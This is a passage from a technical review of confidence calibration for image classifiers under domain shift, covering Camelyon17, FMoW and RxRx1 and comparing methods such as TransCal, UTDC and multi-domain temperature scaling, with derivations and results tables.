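Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, which scanners they use and which patients they treat. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar slides that found staining to be the main source of variation. There, specialised changes to the colours of the training images closed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new hospitals. Koh and colleagues therefore keep two rankings of methods, one of which excludes colour-specific techniques and pre-trained networks. Calibration studies need the same distinction, because a method that varies colours during training uses knowledge of how new hospitals will differ.

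Patients can differ between hospitals in ways that no colour correction would remove. One hospital may treat older or sicker people, or see more of a rare type of cancer. But the share of tumour patches is the same at every hospital, because Koh and colleagues balanced the two classes.

The test hospital in Camelyon17, the fifth of five, was chosen because its patches looked the most distinctive. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 84.9% on the fourth hospital but only 70.3% on the fifth, so the fifth is a hard case and not a typical new hospital. Adding one of its ten slides to the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so its slides aren't simply harder to classify.

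### Four ways to split Camelyon17

Not all Camelyon17 studies use the WILDS split. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use four hospitals for both training and validation, because they wanted networks calibrated at several hospitals at once and so needed validation images from more than one. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) study training on a single domain, and treat hospitals 1 to 3 as one domain by hiding which hospital each patch came from. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) compare pre-trained networks and hold out a hospital of their own choice.

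| Study | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Three hospitals | Fourth hospital, plus held-back patches from the first three | Fifth hospital |
| Wald and colleagues | Four hospitals | Held-back patches from the same four | Fifth hospital |
| Efthymiadis and colleagues | Hospitals 1 to 3, treated as one domain | Held-back patches from the same three, some artificially altered | Hospitals 4 and 5, separately |
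| Naganuma and colleagues | The hospitals not held out | Held-back patches from the same hospitals | One hospital of their choice |

In WILDS, the four hospitals outside the test set have 370,900 patches in total. Wald and colleagues report counts for their own split that add up to more than the whole dataset contains, so the WILDS counts are the ones to use.

The fourth hospital has a different role in each split. Koh and colleagues use it to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so its labels influence their networks even though the networks aren't trained on its patches. Fitting a temperature on it as well would be calibration on an extra labelled domain. In Wald and colleagues' split, the fourth hospital is a source domain, so fitting a temperature on held-back patches is source-only calibration. Efthymiadis and colleagues keep it unseen until the final test.

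These differences make scores hard to compare, because a network trained on four hospitals has seen more variation than one trained on three. The choice of test hospital also matters. Efthymiadis and colleagues quote earlier results in which ordinary training reached 90.58% accuracy on hospital 4 and 82.26% on hospital 5. Their hospital numbers may not follow the order in WILDS, so their hospital 5 isn't necessarily the distinctive one. They report only accuracy, but the difference between the two unseen hospitals shows why a calibration score from one is weak evidence about the other.

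Camelyon17 is easy to confuse with datasets of similar origin, such as PCam, whose patches come from the earlier CAMELYON16 challenge and cover only two hospitals.

### Confidence with only two classes

Camelyon17 has two classes, like Colored MNIST, so confidence can't fall below 50%. Wald and colleagues compute the ECE with ten equal bins between 0 and 1. If patches are sorted by confidence, the lower five bins stay empty.

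The range of possible scores is also narrower than on datasets with many classes. A network that is right on 70.3% of patches has an ECE of 29.7% if it is always certain. On DomainNet's quickdraw drawings, where accuracy was 12.8%, the same certainty would give an ECE of 87.2%. Relative to these values, an ECE of 15% is therefore much worse on Camelyon17 than on quickdraw.

An ECE computed from confidence can also miss errors when overconfidence on some patches cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose a new hospital's stain makes tissue look more like tumour. The network gives 500 patches a tumour probability of 0.9, but only 400 of them (80%) contain tumour. It gives another 500 patches a tumour probability of 0.1, and none of them contain tumour. Its confidence is 0.9 on all 1,000 patches, and it classifies 900 of them (90%) correctly. The ECE is therefore zero, although the tumour probability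 is 10 percentage points too high in both groups.

Temperature scaling can't correct this kind of error. A temperature of about 1.6 would lower the 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it would also raise the 0.1 to 0.2, further from the correct value of zero. Both groups' probabilities need to shift towards "normal", but a higher temperature moves them towards 0.5. Wald and colleagues define calibration for two classes by the probability of the positive class, which would expose both errors here. Measuring the two groups separately is useful whenever a change of stain might favour one class.

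Because Camelyon17 has equal class sizes, even a network perfectly calibrated on it would need a further correction before a pathologist could rely on its probabilities for ordinary slides. Tumour is usually much rarer than normal tissue on those slides. Suppose it makes up 1% of patches, and a network calibrated on balanced data gives a patch a tumour probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Correcting for the rarity of tumour divides the odds by 99, which leaves 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

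### Why 85,054 test patches are less evidence than they seem

The test patches come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide share its staining, its scan and the patient's tissue, so a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify others. Many also overlap, since a patch shares two thirds of its area with the next one to the right, and a pixel that isn't near the edge of the slide can appear in as many as nine patches.

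A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If n patches come from slides with m patches each, they carry about as much information on overall accuracy as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent patches. Here ρ is the correlation between the network's successes on two patches from the same slide. It is zero if a success on one says nothing about the other, and one if the network is either right or wrong on a whole slide. In the test set, n is 85,054 and m is about 8,505. Koh and colleagues don't report ρ, so the values below are only illustrations, for a network with an accuracy of 70%:

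| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent patches | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85,054 | 0.2 points |
| 0.01 | About 990 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | About 100 | 4.6 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of patches, reduces the effective sample size by nearly 99%. The formula assumes slides of equal size, but slides with larger tumours contribute more patches, so a few of them can dominate the result. One slide that Koh and colleagues picked at random held about 6% of the test patches.

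The ECE has the same problem in each of its bins. Chance errors also tend to raise it, because it adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. A one-point difference in ECE between two methods on Camelyon17 may come from one or two slides.

Koh and colleagues ask for ten training runs with different random seeds on Camelyon17, instead of the usual three, because test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test slides, because every run uses the same ten. To estimate the uncertainty from the slides, one can draw ten slides at random with replacement, recompute the ECE and repeat this many times. This is easy because the dataset records which slide each patch came from, but the result would still apply only to one hospital.

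Correlated patches also affect temperature fitting. The 33,560 held-back patches in WILDS come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, often from right next to them. Koh and colleagues provide no test set drawn this way because nobody would have labels for a random selection of patches on a slide but not for the rest. A network may be more accurate on the held-back patches than on a new slide from the same hospital, and a temperature fitted on them would then be too low even for new slides from that hospital. Holding back whole slides would give a fairer source-only baseline.

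### FMoW: satellite images by year and region

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. The task is to recognise what a building or piece of land is used for, with 62 classes such as shopping mall, road bridge and educational institution. Koh and colleagues resized the ordinary colour images to 224 × 224 pixels. They list 523,846 images, which is the full set of colour images, but the five parts of their split contain only 141,696.

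A domain in FMoW combines a year with one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Only the years are new at test time, because all five regions appear in training. The training, validation and test images show different places, so a network can't score well by memorizing particular buildings. Koh and colleagues report average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region.

The changes in time and region interact. With ordinary training, accuracy on images from the training years was 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from the test years, it fell to 32.3% in Africa but stayed above 55% in every other region. Someone fitting a temperature on the earlier images would see no sign that Africa needed special treatment.

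An ECE over the whole test set could easily hide poor calibration in Africa, which has far fewer images than most other regions. If the network is overconfident in Africa and slightly underconfident elsewhere, the errors can also partly cancel within a bin. Computing the ECE for each region avoids both effects.

FMoW combines covariate shift with a shift in class shares across regions. Africa has a much larger share of single residential units than the other regions and a much smaller share of recreational facilities, and Koh and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the drop in accuracy. They found no similarly large change in class shares over time. New satellite sensors came into use during the period, including one in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than falling suddenly when that sensor arrived. If calibration also worsens gradually, a temperature fitted on the validation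 years will be closer to the right value for the test years than one fitted on the training years, but still too low.

Researchers also divide FMoW into domains in different ways. Koh and colleagues treat each year as a domain when they test training methods that need separate domains. Wald and colleagues treat each region as a domain and report accuracy on the worst unseen region.

### RxRx1: cell images by experimental batch

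RxRx1 consists of fluorescence microscope images of human cells, taken in an automated laboratory run by the company Recursion in Salt Lake City. The laboratory treats the cells with short RNA molecules, each designed to reduce the activity of one gene, and the network has to recognise the treatment. There are 1,139 classes: 1,108 treatments, 30 more treatments used as controls, and untreated cells.

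The laboratory ran the same experiment 51 times, and each run, or batch, is a domain. The laboratory tried to keep conditions constant, but small differences in temperature, humidity or chemical concentration still change how the cells look. Each batch uses four plates with 308 small wells each, and the dataset contains two images of each well. Koh and colleagues removed 154 poor images, leaving 125,510.

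Unlike the other datasets, RxRx1 takes its labels from the laboratory's knowledge of which treatment it put in each well, rather than from someone's judgment of the image. This should keep wrong labels rare, but many treatments have subtle effects, so an image may not contain enough information to identify its treatment. Ordinary training produced correct predictions on only 29.9% of images from new batches, and at that accuracy a calibrated network would have to express low confidence on most of them.

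In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) use RxRx1 to test calibration with extra labelled domains. They train on the 33 training batches, calibrate on half of the images from the four validation batches and test on the 14 test batches. They compute the ECE for each batch and average the results, because a low ECE on pooled images can hide a high ECE in a single batch.

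The validation and test batches have different mixes of cell types. Each batch uses one of four types, and the four validation batches contain one of each. (Koh and colleagues list three validation batches for U2OS, the rarest type, but their totals leave room for only one.) HUVEC, the most common type, makes up one of the four validation batches and seven of the 14 test batches, while U2OS makes up one validation batch and one test batch. Networks do better on HUVEC and worse on U2OS, so accuracy was lower on the validation batches (19.4%) than on the test batches. A temperature fitted on the validation batches may then be too high for the test batches, whereas the usual error is a temperature that is too low.

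RxRx1 also has correlated images, since each well appears twice. The images that Koh and colleagues hold back from the training batches are second pictures of wells used in training, so they give an optimistic baseline, as the held-back patches in Camelyon17 do. But RxRx1's 14 test batches are much more informative about new domains than Camelyon17's one test hospital, because they show how calibration varies between batches.

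Nearly every treatment appears once in every batch, so class proportions hardly change between batches, but covariate shift may still not hold exactly. Koh and colleagues explain that batch conditions often affect cells through the same biological processes as the treatments. Cells may be crowded because a treatment made them multiply, or because the batch had a richer growth medium. The most likely treatment for the same image can therefore differ between batches, and no reweighting of source images would correct the network's confidence.

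## Experiments that use unlabelled images from the test domain

People can often collect images from a new domain well before anyone labels them. A hospital, for example, can scan its first few hundred slides before a pathologist has outlined any tumours. Experiments with unlabelled target images apply to this situation. They can't show how well calibrated a classifier would be on a domain without any images from it, because each method uses those images to fit a separate correction for each target domain.

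### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, one can calculate the average loss on the target from labelled source images by giving each the weight w(x), the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the source domain. To derive this, let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on image x with true class y. The average loss on the target is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell] &= \sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\\
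&= \sum_x P_{\text{source}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line multiplies and divides by P_source(x), which must not be zero for any target image, and the third relies on covariate shift.

Suppose line drawings make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, and the rest are photos. If the average loss is 1.5 on drawings and 0.2 on photos, the overall average loss is 0.33 on the source and 0.85 on the target. The weights are 5 for drawings and 0.56 for photos. The weighted source average is 0.1 × 5 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.2, which is also 0.85.

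Weighted temperature scaling puts these weights into the usual fit:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_T \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log p_T(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr]$$

Here p_T is the network's probability at temperature T. In the example, each drawing counts about nine times as much as each photo, so T moves towards the value that suits drawings. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) credits the method to Pampari and Ermon, who proposed it in 2020.

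### Estimating the weights

The weights come from a second classifier that has learned to tell source images from target images. By Bayes' rule,

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of images used to train the second classifier. If these are equal, a source image that the classifier considers 80% likely to come from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

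The estimate becomes unreliable when the domains barely overlap. The second classifier then correctly identifies nearly every source image and gives it a weight close to zero, while a few unusual images get very large weights. Suppose 990 of 1,000 validation images have a weight of 0.01 and the other ten have a weight of 99. Those ten images make up about 99% of the total weight, so the temperature depends almost entirely on them.

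Large weights are also the hardest to estimate. A target probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error in the probability can change the weight tenfold. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) show in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that if neither the true nor the estimated weights exceed M, the mean squared error of the weights is at most (M + 1)⁴ times that of the second classifier's probabilities. For M = 9, that factor is 10,000. The actual error may be much smaller, but the limit shows why keeping the weights low might help.

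### TransCal

Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, calibrates networks that have already learned from the target images through domain adaptation. One adaptation method, CDAN, trains the network's features so that a second classifier can't easily tell which domain an image came from, which should increase the overlap between the domains. But on Office-Home, Wang and colleagues found that the adaptation methods with higher target accuracy also had higher ECE.

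TransCal differs from weighted temperature scaling in that it minimises a weighted ECE instead of a weighted NLL, reduces large weights, and corrects the estimated error for chance variation.

Wang and colleagues call the weighted error an unbiased estimate of the target error when the weights are correct. The identity guarantees this for losses computed per image and then averaged, such as the NLL. The ECE takes an absolute value for each bin, so chance differences within a bin don't average out. A weighted ECE may still be a reasonable estimate, but it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

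TransCal reduces large weights by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 99 becomes about 10. With λ = 0, all weights are equal and the fit is ordinary source-only calibration. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated error, so it may choose a λ that makes the estimate smaller but no more accurate.

The correction for chance uses control variates, quantities that vary together with the estimate and whose true average is known. If u is the estimated error and t is a quantity with the known average τ, the corrected estimate is

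$$u^{*} = u - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,(t-\tau)$$

Its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of u, where ρ is the correlation between u and t. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36% of the original. As t, TransCal first uses the weights, which should average one, and then the share of correct predictions on source images, which should equal the mean confidence if the network is calibrated there. Both averages are approximate, since raising the weights to a power changes their mean and the network may be miscalibrated on the source.

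Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on pairs of Office-Home domains, one as the source and the other as the target. They started from ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet, held back 20% of each dataset for validation and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average ECE in per cent for three adaptation methods. CPCS is an earlier method, which Park and colleagues published in 2020. It weights the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

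| Calibration | CDAN (nine pairs) | MDD (six pairs) | MCD (six pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.7 | 28.4 |
| Source-only temperature | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| CPCS | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| TransCal | 13.5 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Oracle | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

TransCal closed 31% of the gap between source-only and oracle calibration with CDAN, and about half of it with MDD and MCD. CPCS did no better overall than a source-only temperature, so weighting alone wasn't enough. TransCal's control variates mattered most. Without them, its average calibration error with CDAN rose to 18.6%, worse than source-only calibration, while removing the power λ raised it only to 14.5%.

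Results differ widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. With art as the source and real-world images as the target, TransCal's ECE was 5.1%, close to the oracle's 4.8%. From art to clipart, it was 22.9%, compared with the oracle's 5.8%. From real-world to product images, TransCal raised the ECE from 14.5% without calibration to 15.6%. The table has no pairs with product images as the source.

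### TransCal with product images as the source

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Bar-Ilan University, tested TransCal on the nine Office-Home pairs with art, clipart or product images as the source, leaving out the three with real-world images as the source. The networks used CDAN+E, a variant of CDAN, and Penso ran TransCal with Wang and colleagues' code. TransCal's average ECE was 22.1%, compared with 16.8% for source-only calibration.

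TransCal failed most clearly with product images as the source. Its temperatures were between 0.95 and 1.03, which left the networks practically uncalibrated, while the oracle's were between 2.24 and 3.49.

The new pairs explain only part of the disagreement, because the results also differ on the six pairs that appear in both studies. On those six, TransCal's calibration error averaged 13.2% in Wang and colleagues' results, compared with 16.4% for source-only calibration. In Penso's results, TransCal had the higher average error, at 16.3% compared with 14.2%. Penso's figures for single pairs use the adaptive ECE, which puts equal numbers of images in each bin. Over all nine pairs, the adaptive and ordinary ECE gave almost the same averages, so the difference in measure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The slightly different adaptation method may have contributed. Together, the two studies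 don't show that TransCal reliably improves on a source-only temperature.

To find out why weighting fails, Penso divided the source validation images for the art-to-clipart pair into five groups by how much they resemble the target. Accuracy was about the same in all five groups and well above the accuracy on the target, so giving more weight to target-like images couldn't show that the network makes more mistakes on clipart. The second classifier may have relied on differences that don't affect how hard an image is to classify, or too few of the art images may resemble clipart. Penso concludes that target-like source images are no more relevant to calibration than others, which is a strong claim to base on one pair.

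### Estimating target accuracy bin by bin

Penso's own method, Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC), measures confidence on the target images themselves. This needs no labels. The missing quantity is accuracy, and the ECE only requires the accuracy of each bin, so it isn't necessary to know which predictions are correct. UTDC estimates these accuracies in four steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on source validation images, and estimate its accuracy on the target images.
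2. Sort the source validation images by confidence into M bins of equal size, and measure the accuracy in each.
3. Multiply each of these accuracies by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. Sort the target images into M bins of equal size in the same way, and find the temperature at which their mean confidences are closest to the estimated accuracies.

In symbols,

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\,r\,a_m - c_m(T)\,\bigr|$$

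where r is the ratio from step 3, a_m is the accuracy in source bin m, and c_m(T) is the mean confidence in target bin m at temperature T. Suppose accuracy is 80% on the source and an estimated 60% on the target, so the ratio is 0.75. Source bins with accuracies of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 then give estimates of 0.45, 0.64 and 0.71 for the target.

Penso compares several ways to estimate the overall target accuracy. One makes 50 altered copies of the source validation set, for example by cropping or blurring the images. The original labels still apply, so the method can measure the accuracy on each copy. It also measures how far each copy's features lie from those of the original set. It then fits a straight line to these 50 points and uses it to predict the target accuracy from the target set's distance to the original set. A simpler method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source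 images below it equals the source error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is the estimated target error rate.

On Office-Home, the estimates from altered copies were off by 3.3 points on average, and those from the threshold by 5.1. With the altered copies, UTDC gave the following adaptive ECE, in per cent, averaged over the nine pairs. DANN is an older adaptation method that works similarly to CDAN.

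| Calibration | CDAN+E | DANN+E | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Source-only temperature | 16.7 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| TransCal | 22.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
| UTDC | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| UTDC with the true target accuracy | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Oracle | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

With CDAN+E, UTDC closed 76% of the gap between source-only and oracle calibration. On six pairs of DomainNet's real, painting and sketch domains, also with CDAN+E, it reduced the average calibration error from 12.4% for source-only calibration to 6.6%. Those pairs exclude infographics and quickdraw, the domains on which networks are least accurate.

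The method relies on accuracy falling by the same ratio in every bin. Penso illustrates this with one pair, clipart to product, but it need not be true in general. In the example above, the network might still be right on 95% of its most confident target images and make nearly all its additional errors on the others. The true accuracies could then be 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95, which also average 60%, and UTDC would lower the top bin's confidence towards 0.71 although the correct value is 0.95.

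This probably happened with CDAN+E when product images were the source and real-world images the target. UTDC's error was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the oracle. The error was similar, at 10.8%, when the true target accuracy was used, which rules out the estimate of overall accuracy and leaves the equal ratio as the most plausible cause. With DANN, UTDC raised the error on this pair from 15.9% without calibration to 18.6%. The thesis states that UTDC was better on all tasks, but its table contradicts this for several of the pairs with real-world images as the target.

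### Expectation Consistency Loss

Dong and colleagues use the target images to train the classifier itself. Each training step uses one batch of labelled source images and one of unlabelled target images. For PACS, they use each domain as the target in turn. They describe no separate target images for testing, so the network may have seen the test images, without labels, during training. A hospital using this method would have to retrain the classifier on its own slides, whereas TransCal and UTDC only need to find a new temperature for an already adapted network.

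The method starts from the fact that covariate shift doesn't always harm calibration. Let q(x) be the probability that the network's prediction for image x is correct. Among images with confidence c, accuracy is the average of q(x). If this average is the same in both domains for every c, the network is as well calibrated on the target as on the source. Dong and colleagues call this equality the expectation consistency condition, and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for accuracy at each confidence level to match across the domains. For example, the source images with confidence 0.8 might be split equally between q(x) = 0.7 and q(x) = 0.9, while all such target images have q(x) = 0.8. Accuracy at this confidence is then 80% in both domains.

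Their loss measures how far the network is from meeting the condition. For the confidence of the predicted class, it is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j^{\text{target}}}{n^{\text{target}}}\,\bigl|\bar{q}_j^{\,\text{source}} - \bar{q}_j^{\,\text{target}}\bigr|$$

where B is the number of confidence bins, n_j is the number of target images in bin j, and q̄_j is the average estimate of q(x) in that bin for each domain. Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary classification loss on source images. To make this possible, Dong and colleagues let each image belong partly to several bins, so that a small change in confidence produces a small change in the loss. They also keep running averages for each bin, because a batch of 100 images is too small to estimate them reliably.

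The method's weak point is its estimate of q(x), which comes from an additional output layer trained on source labels to predict whether the network's predictions are correct. If this layer overestimates q(x) on sketches, the loss can be close to zero while the network remains overconfident on them. The proof applies to the true q(x), so it doesn't guarantee that minimising the estimated loss will calibrate the network.

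PseudoCal, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024, blends target images to create an artificial dataset, labels it using the network's own predictions and fits a temperature to it. According to Dong and colleagues, its success depends mainly on how closely the artificial images resemble the target, but it still did well in their experiments. The table shows the ECE in per cent for ResNet-50 on PACS, by target domain.

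| Calibration | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 33.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| Source-only temperature | 20.9 | 31.9 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| TransCal | 22.2 | 17.1 | 25.2 | 11.4 | 19.0 |
| PseudoCal | 7.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | 6.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Oracle | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

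PseudoCal's average ECE came within about half a point of the new loss's, without retraining the network. The difference was larger for some other networks. For a Wide-ResNet tested on cartoons, ECE was 16.2% with PseudoCal and 7.6% with the new loss. Retraining also changed accuracy on PACS by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, depending on the network and target.

On digits, the hardest target was SVHN, with MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail) as the source. The new loss reduced the ECE of LeNet-5, a small early network, from 61.9% to 21.5%, while PseudoCal reduced it only to 52.4%. An ECE of 21.5% is still far too high for the network's confidence to be reliable. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the loss reduced the ECE of a large transformer from 55.8% to 12.9%, and PseudoCal reduced it to 15.7%.

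Dong and colleagues also compare errors on the source and target domains, to show that a network calibrated on the source is much worse on the target. With photos as the PACS target, they report an error of 3.84% on the source and 22.3% on the target. But in their main results, they list 3.84% as the oracle's error on photos and 22.3% as the uncalibrated network's error on photos, with the same standard deviations as in the source-target comparison. The figures for ImageNet-Sketch, 1.47% and 55.8%, repeat in the same way. One of the two descriptions is presumably wrong, so it is unclear how well these networks were calibrated on the source.

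The ECE of 22.3% on photos is surprising, since Choi and colleagues measured about 1% there with a source-only temperature. If Dong and colleagues' network was overconfident throughout, its accuracy on photos can't have been above 78%, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 reached 97.8%. The results tables give accuracy only as a change from the uncalibrated network, so they don't show whether it was this low. A weak network's ECE can fall much further than a well-trained one's, so the large improvements on PACS may not occur with a well-trained network.

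## Experiments that calibrate on labelled domains kept out of training

The experiments in this group calibrate a classifier on labelled domains kept out of training, and use no images from the target domain. For example, a camera maker may have no pictures from a new camera but have labelled pictures from several older ones. It could train a classifier on pictures from one older camera and calibrate it on pictures from the others. A classifier makes more mistakes on cameras it wasn't trained on, so a temperature fitted on those cameras should suit the new one better than one fitted on held-back pictures from the training camera.

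### How Gong and colleagues divide the domains

Gong and colleagues use 12 splits of Office-Home, each with one source domain, two calibration domains and one target domain. Only four classifiers have to be trained, because the choice of target doesn't affect training. They are ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Gong and colleagues randomly divide each domain into 80% for training or testing and 20% for choosing settings or calibrating. Art has 2,427 images and each of the other domains has about 4,400, so two calibration domains together provide about 1,360 to 1,760 labelled images.

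Each DomainNet split uses two domains for training, three for calibration and the sixth for testing. There are 15 possible training pairs and four possible test domains for each, which makes 60 splits. A pre-trained ResNet-18 supplies the image features, and a smaller network learns to classify them. Calibration uses a tenth of the test images from each calibration domain.

### Why the calibration domains should resemble the target

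Gong and colleagues' bound on the gap between the calibration loss and the target loss takes only a few steps to derive. Let ℓ be the NLL of one image at some fixed temperature, and let w(x) be the image's weight as before, with the calibration domains in place of the source. Under covariate shift, the average target loss equals the average of wℓ over the calibration domains, so

$$\begin{aligned}
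\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]\bigr| &= \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[(1-w)\,\ell]\bigr|\\
&\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[(1-w)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell^2]}\\
&\le \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[(1-w)^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell^2]\Bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The weights average one, so the term with (1 − w)² is their variance:

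$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \sum_x \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)^2}{P_{\text{cal}}(x)} - 1$$

The variance is zero if the calibration and target images have the same distribution. It grows as the two distributions become more different, and the bound becomes infinite if some target images have no counterpart among the calibration images.

If the gap between the calibration loss and the target loss is at most ε at every temperature, then the temperature that minimises the calibration loss has a target loss within 2ε of the lowest that any temperature can achieve.

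The second line of the derivation is more informative than the third because it correctly gives a gap of zero when the distributions are identical, while the third still allows a gap of half the mean squared loss. Gong and colleagues focus on the variance term because only it depends on the target. But changing the calibration domains also changes the loss term, and a domain of difficult images can raise it.

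Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, ran an experiment in which the variance can be calculated exactly. They trained LeNet-5 to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and changed the class proportions between source and target, so all images of a class have the same weight. The experiment has no extra domains, so they calibrated on source images.

| Class ratio in source and target | Variance of weights | ECE, source-only temperature (%) | ECE, temperature fitted with true weights (%) | ECE, oracle (%) |
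|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:5 and 3:4 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2:3 and 5:1 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1:4 and 4:1 | 2.25 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 5:1 and 1:3 | 2.45 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The ECE of a source-only temperature rises with the variance, which is consistent with the bound. But each row uses a different pair of classes, and the networks in the first two rows had an ECE of only about 2% before calibration. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the two classes and the 8:1 source ratio fixed. The difference between source-only and oracle calibration still grew as the target ratio moved away from the source ratio.

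Gong and colleagues can't calculate the weights without target images, so they use the bound only as an argument for varied calibration domains.

### One temperature or several

Their simplest method, set-level calibration, pools the calibration images, fits one temperature and applies it to every target image.

The nearest-cluster method sorts the calibration images into groups with similar features, eight on Office-Home and nine on DomainNet, and fits a separate temperature to each group. A target image gets the temperature of the group whose centre is closest to its features. The sorting doesn't use domain labels, so a realistic painting may be grouped with the photos.

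The regression method uses the same groups to fit a linear model that predicts a group's temperature from its average features. It then applies the model to each target image to predict a temperature for that image. The predicted temperature can differ from every group's temperature, which might help with images unlike any in the calibration domains. But a ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, and there are only eight or nine groups to fit, so many different linear models would fit them perfectly.

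Gong and colleagues also average the logits from the three methods and call the result an ensemble. Each method divides the same logits by its own temperature, so averaging the results is equivalent to dividing the logits by the harmonic mean of the three temperatures. For temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, the harmonic mean is 2.

### Results by target domain

The tables give the average ECE in per cent for each target. They list the domains from least to most realistic, according to Gong and colleagues. The first table is for Office-Home.

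| Calibration | Clipart | Art | Product | Real-world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.74 | 9.31 | 5.66 | 4.92 | 8.66 |
| Source-only | 18.02 | 10.79 | 6.90 | 6.09 | 10.45 |
| Set-level | 9.96 | 4.21 | 5.57 | 7.47 | 6.80 |
| Nearest cluster | 11.43 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 6.49 | 6.98 |
| Regression | 12.00 | 4.61 | 5.11 | 6.03 | 6.94 |
| Ensemble | 11.31 | 4.14 | 4.69 | 5.98 | 6.53 |
| Oracle | 4.10 | 3.56 | 4.10 | 4.01 | 3.94 |

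The second is for DomainNet.

| Calibration | Quickdraw | Infograph | Sketch | Clipart | Painting | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.42 | 23.99 | 16.65 | 11.63 | 16.43 | 11.82 | 16.99 |
| Source-only | 20.24 | 24.58 | 17.06 | 11.67 | 16.83 | 11.24 | 16.93 |
| Set-level | 10.01 | 7.39 | 3.52 | 6.83 | 5.87 | 13.38 | 7.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.10 | 7.91 | 3.04 | 6.06 | 4.17 | 9.35 | 6.44 |
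| Regression | 11.72 | 11.93 | 7.29 | 8.49 | 7.08 | 9.55 | 9.34 |
| Ensemble | 9.81 | 9.51 | 3.12 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.15 | 6.66 |
| Oracle | 0.68 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 2.51 | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

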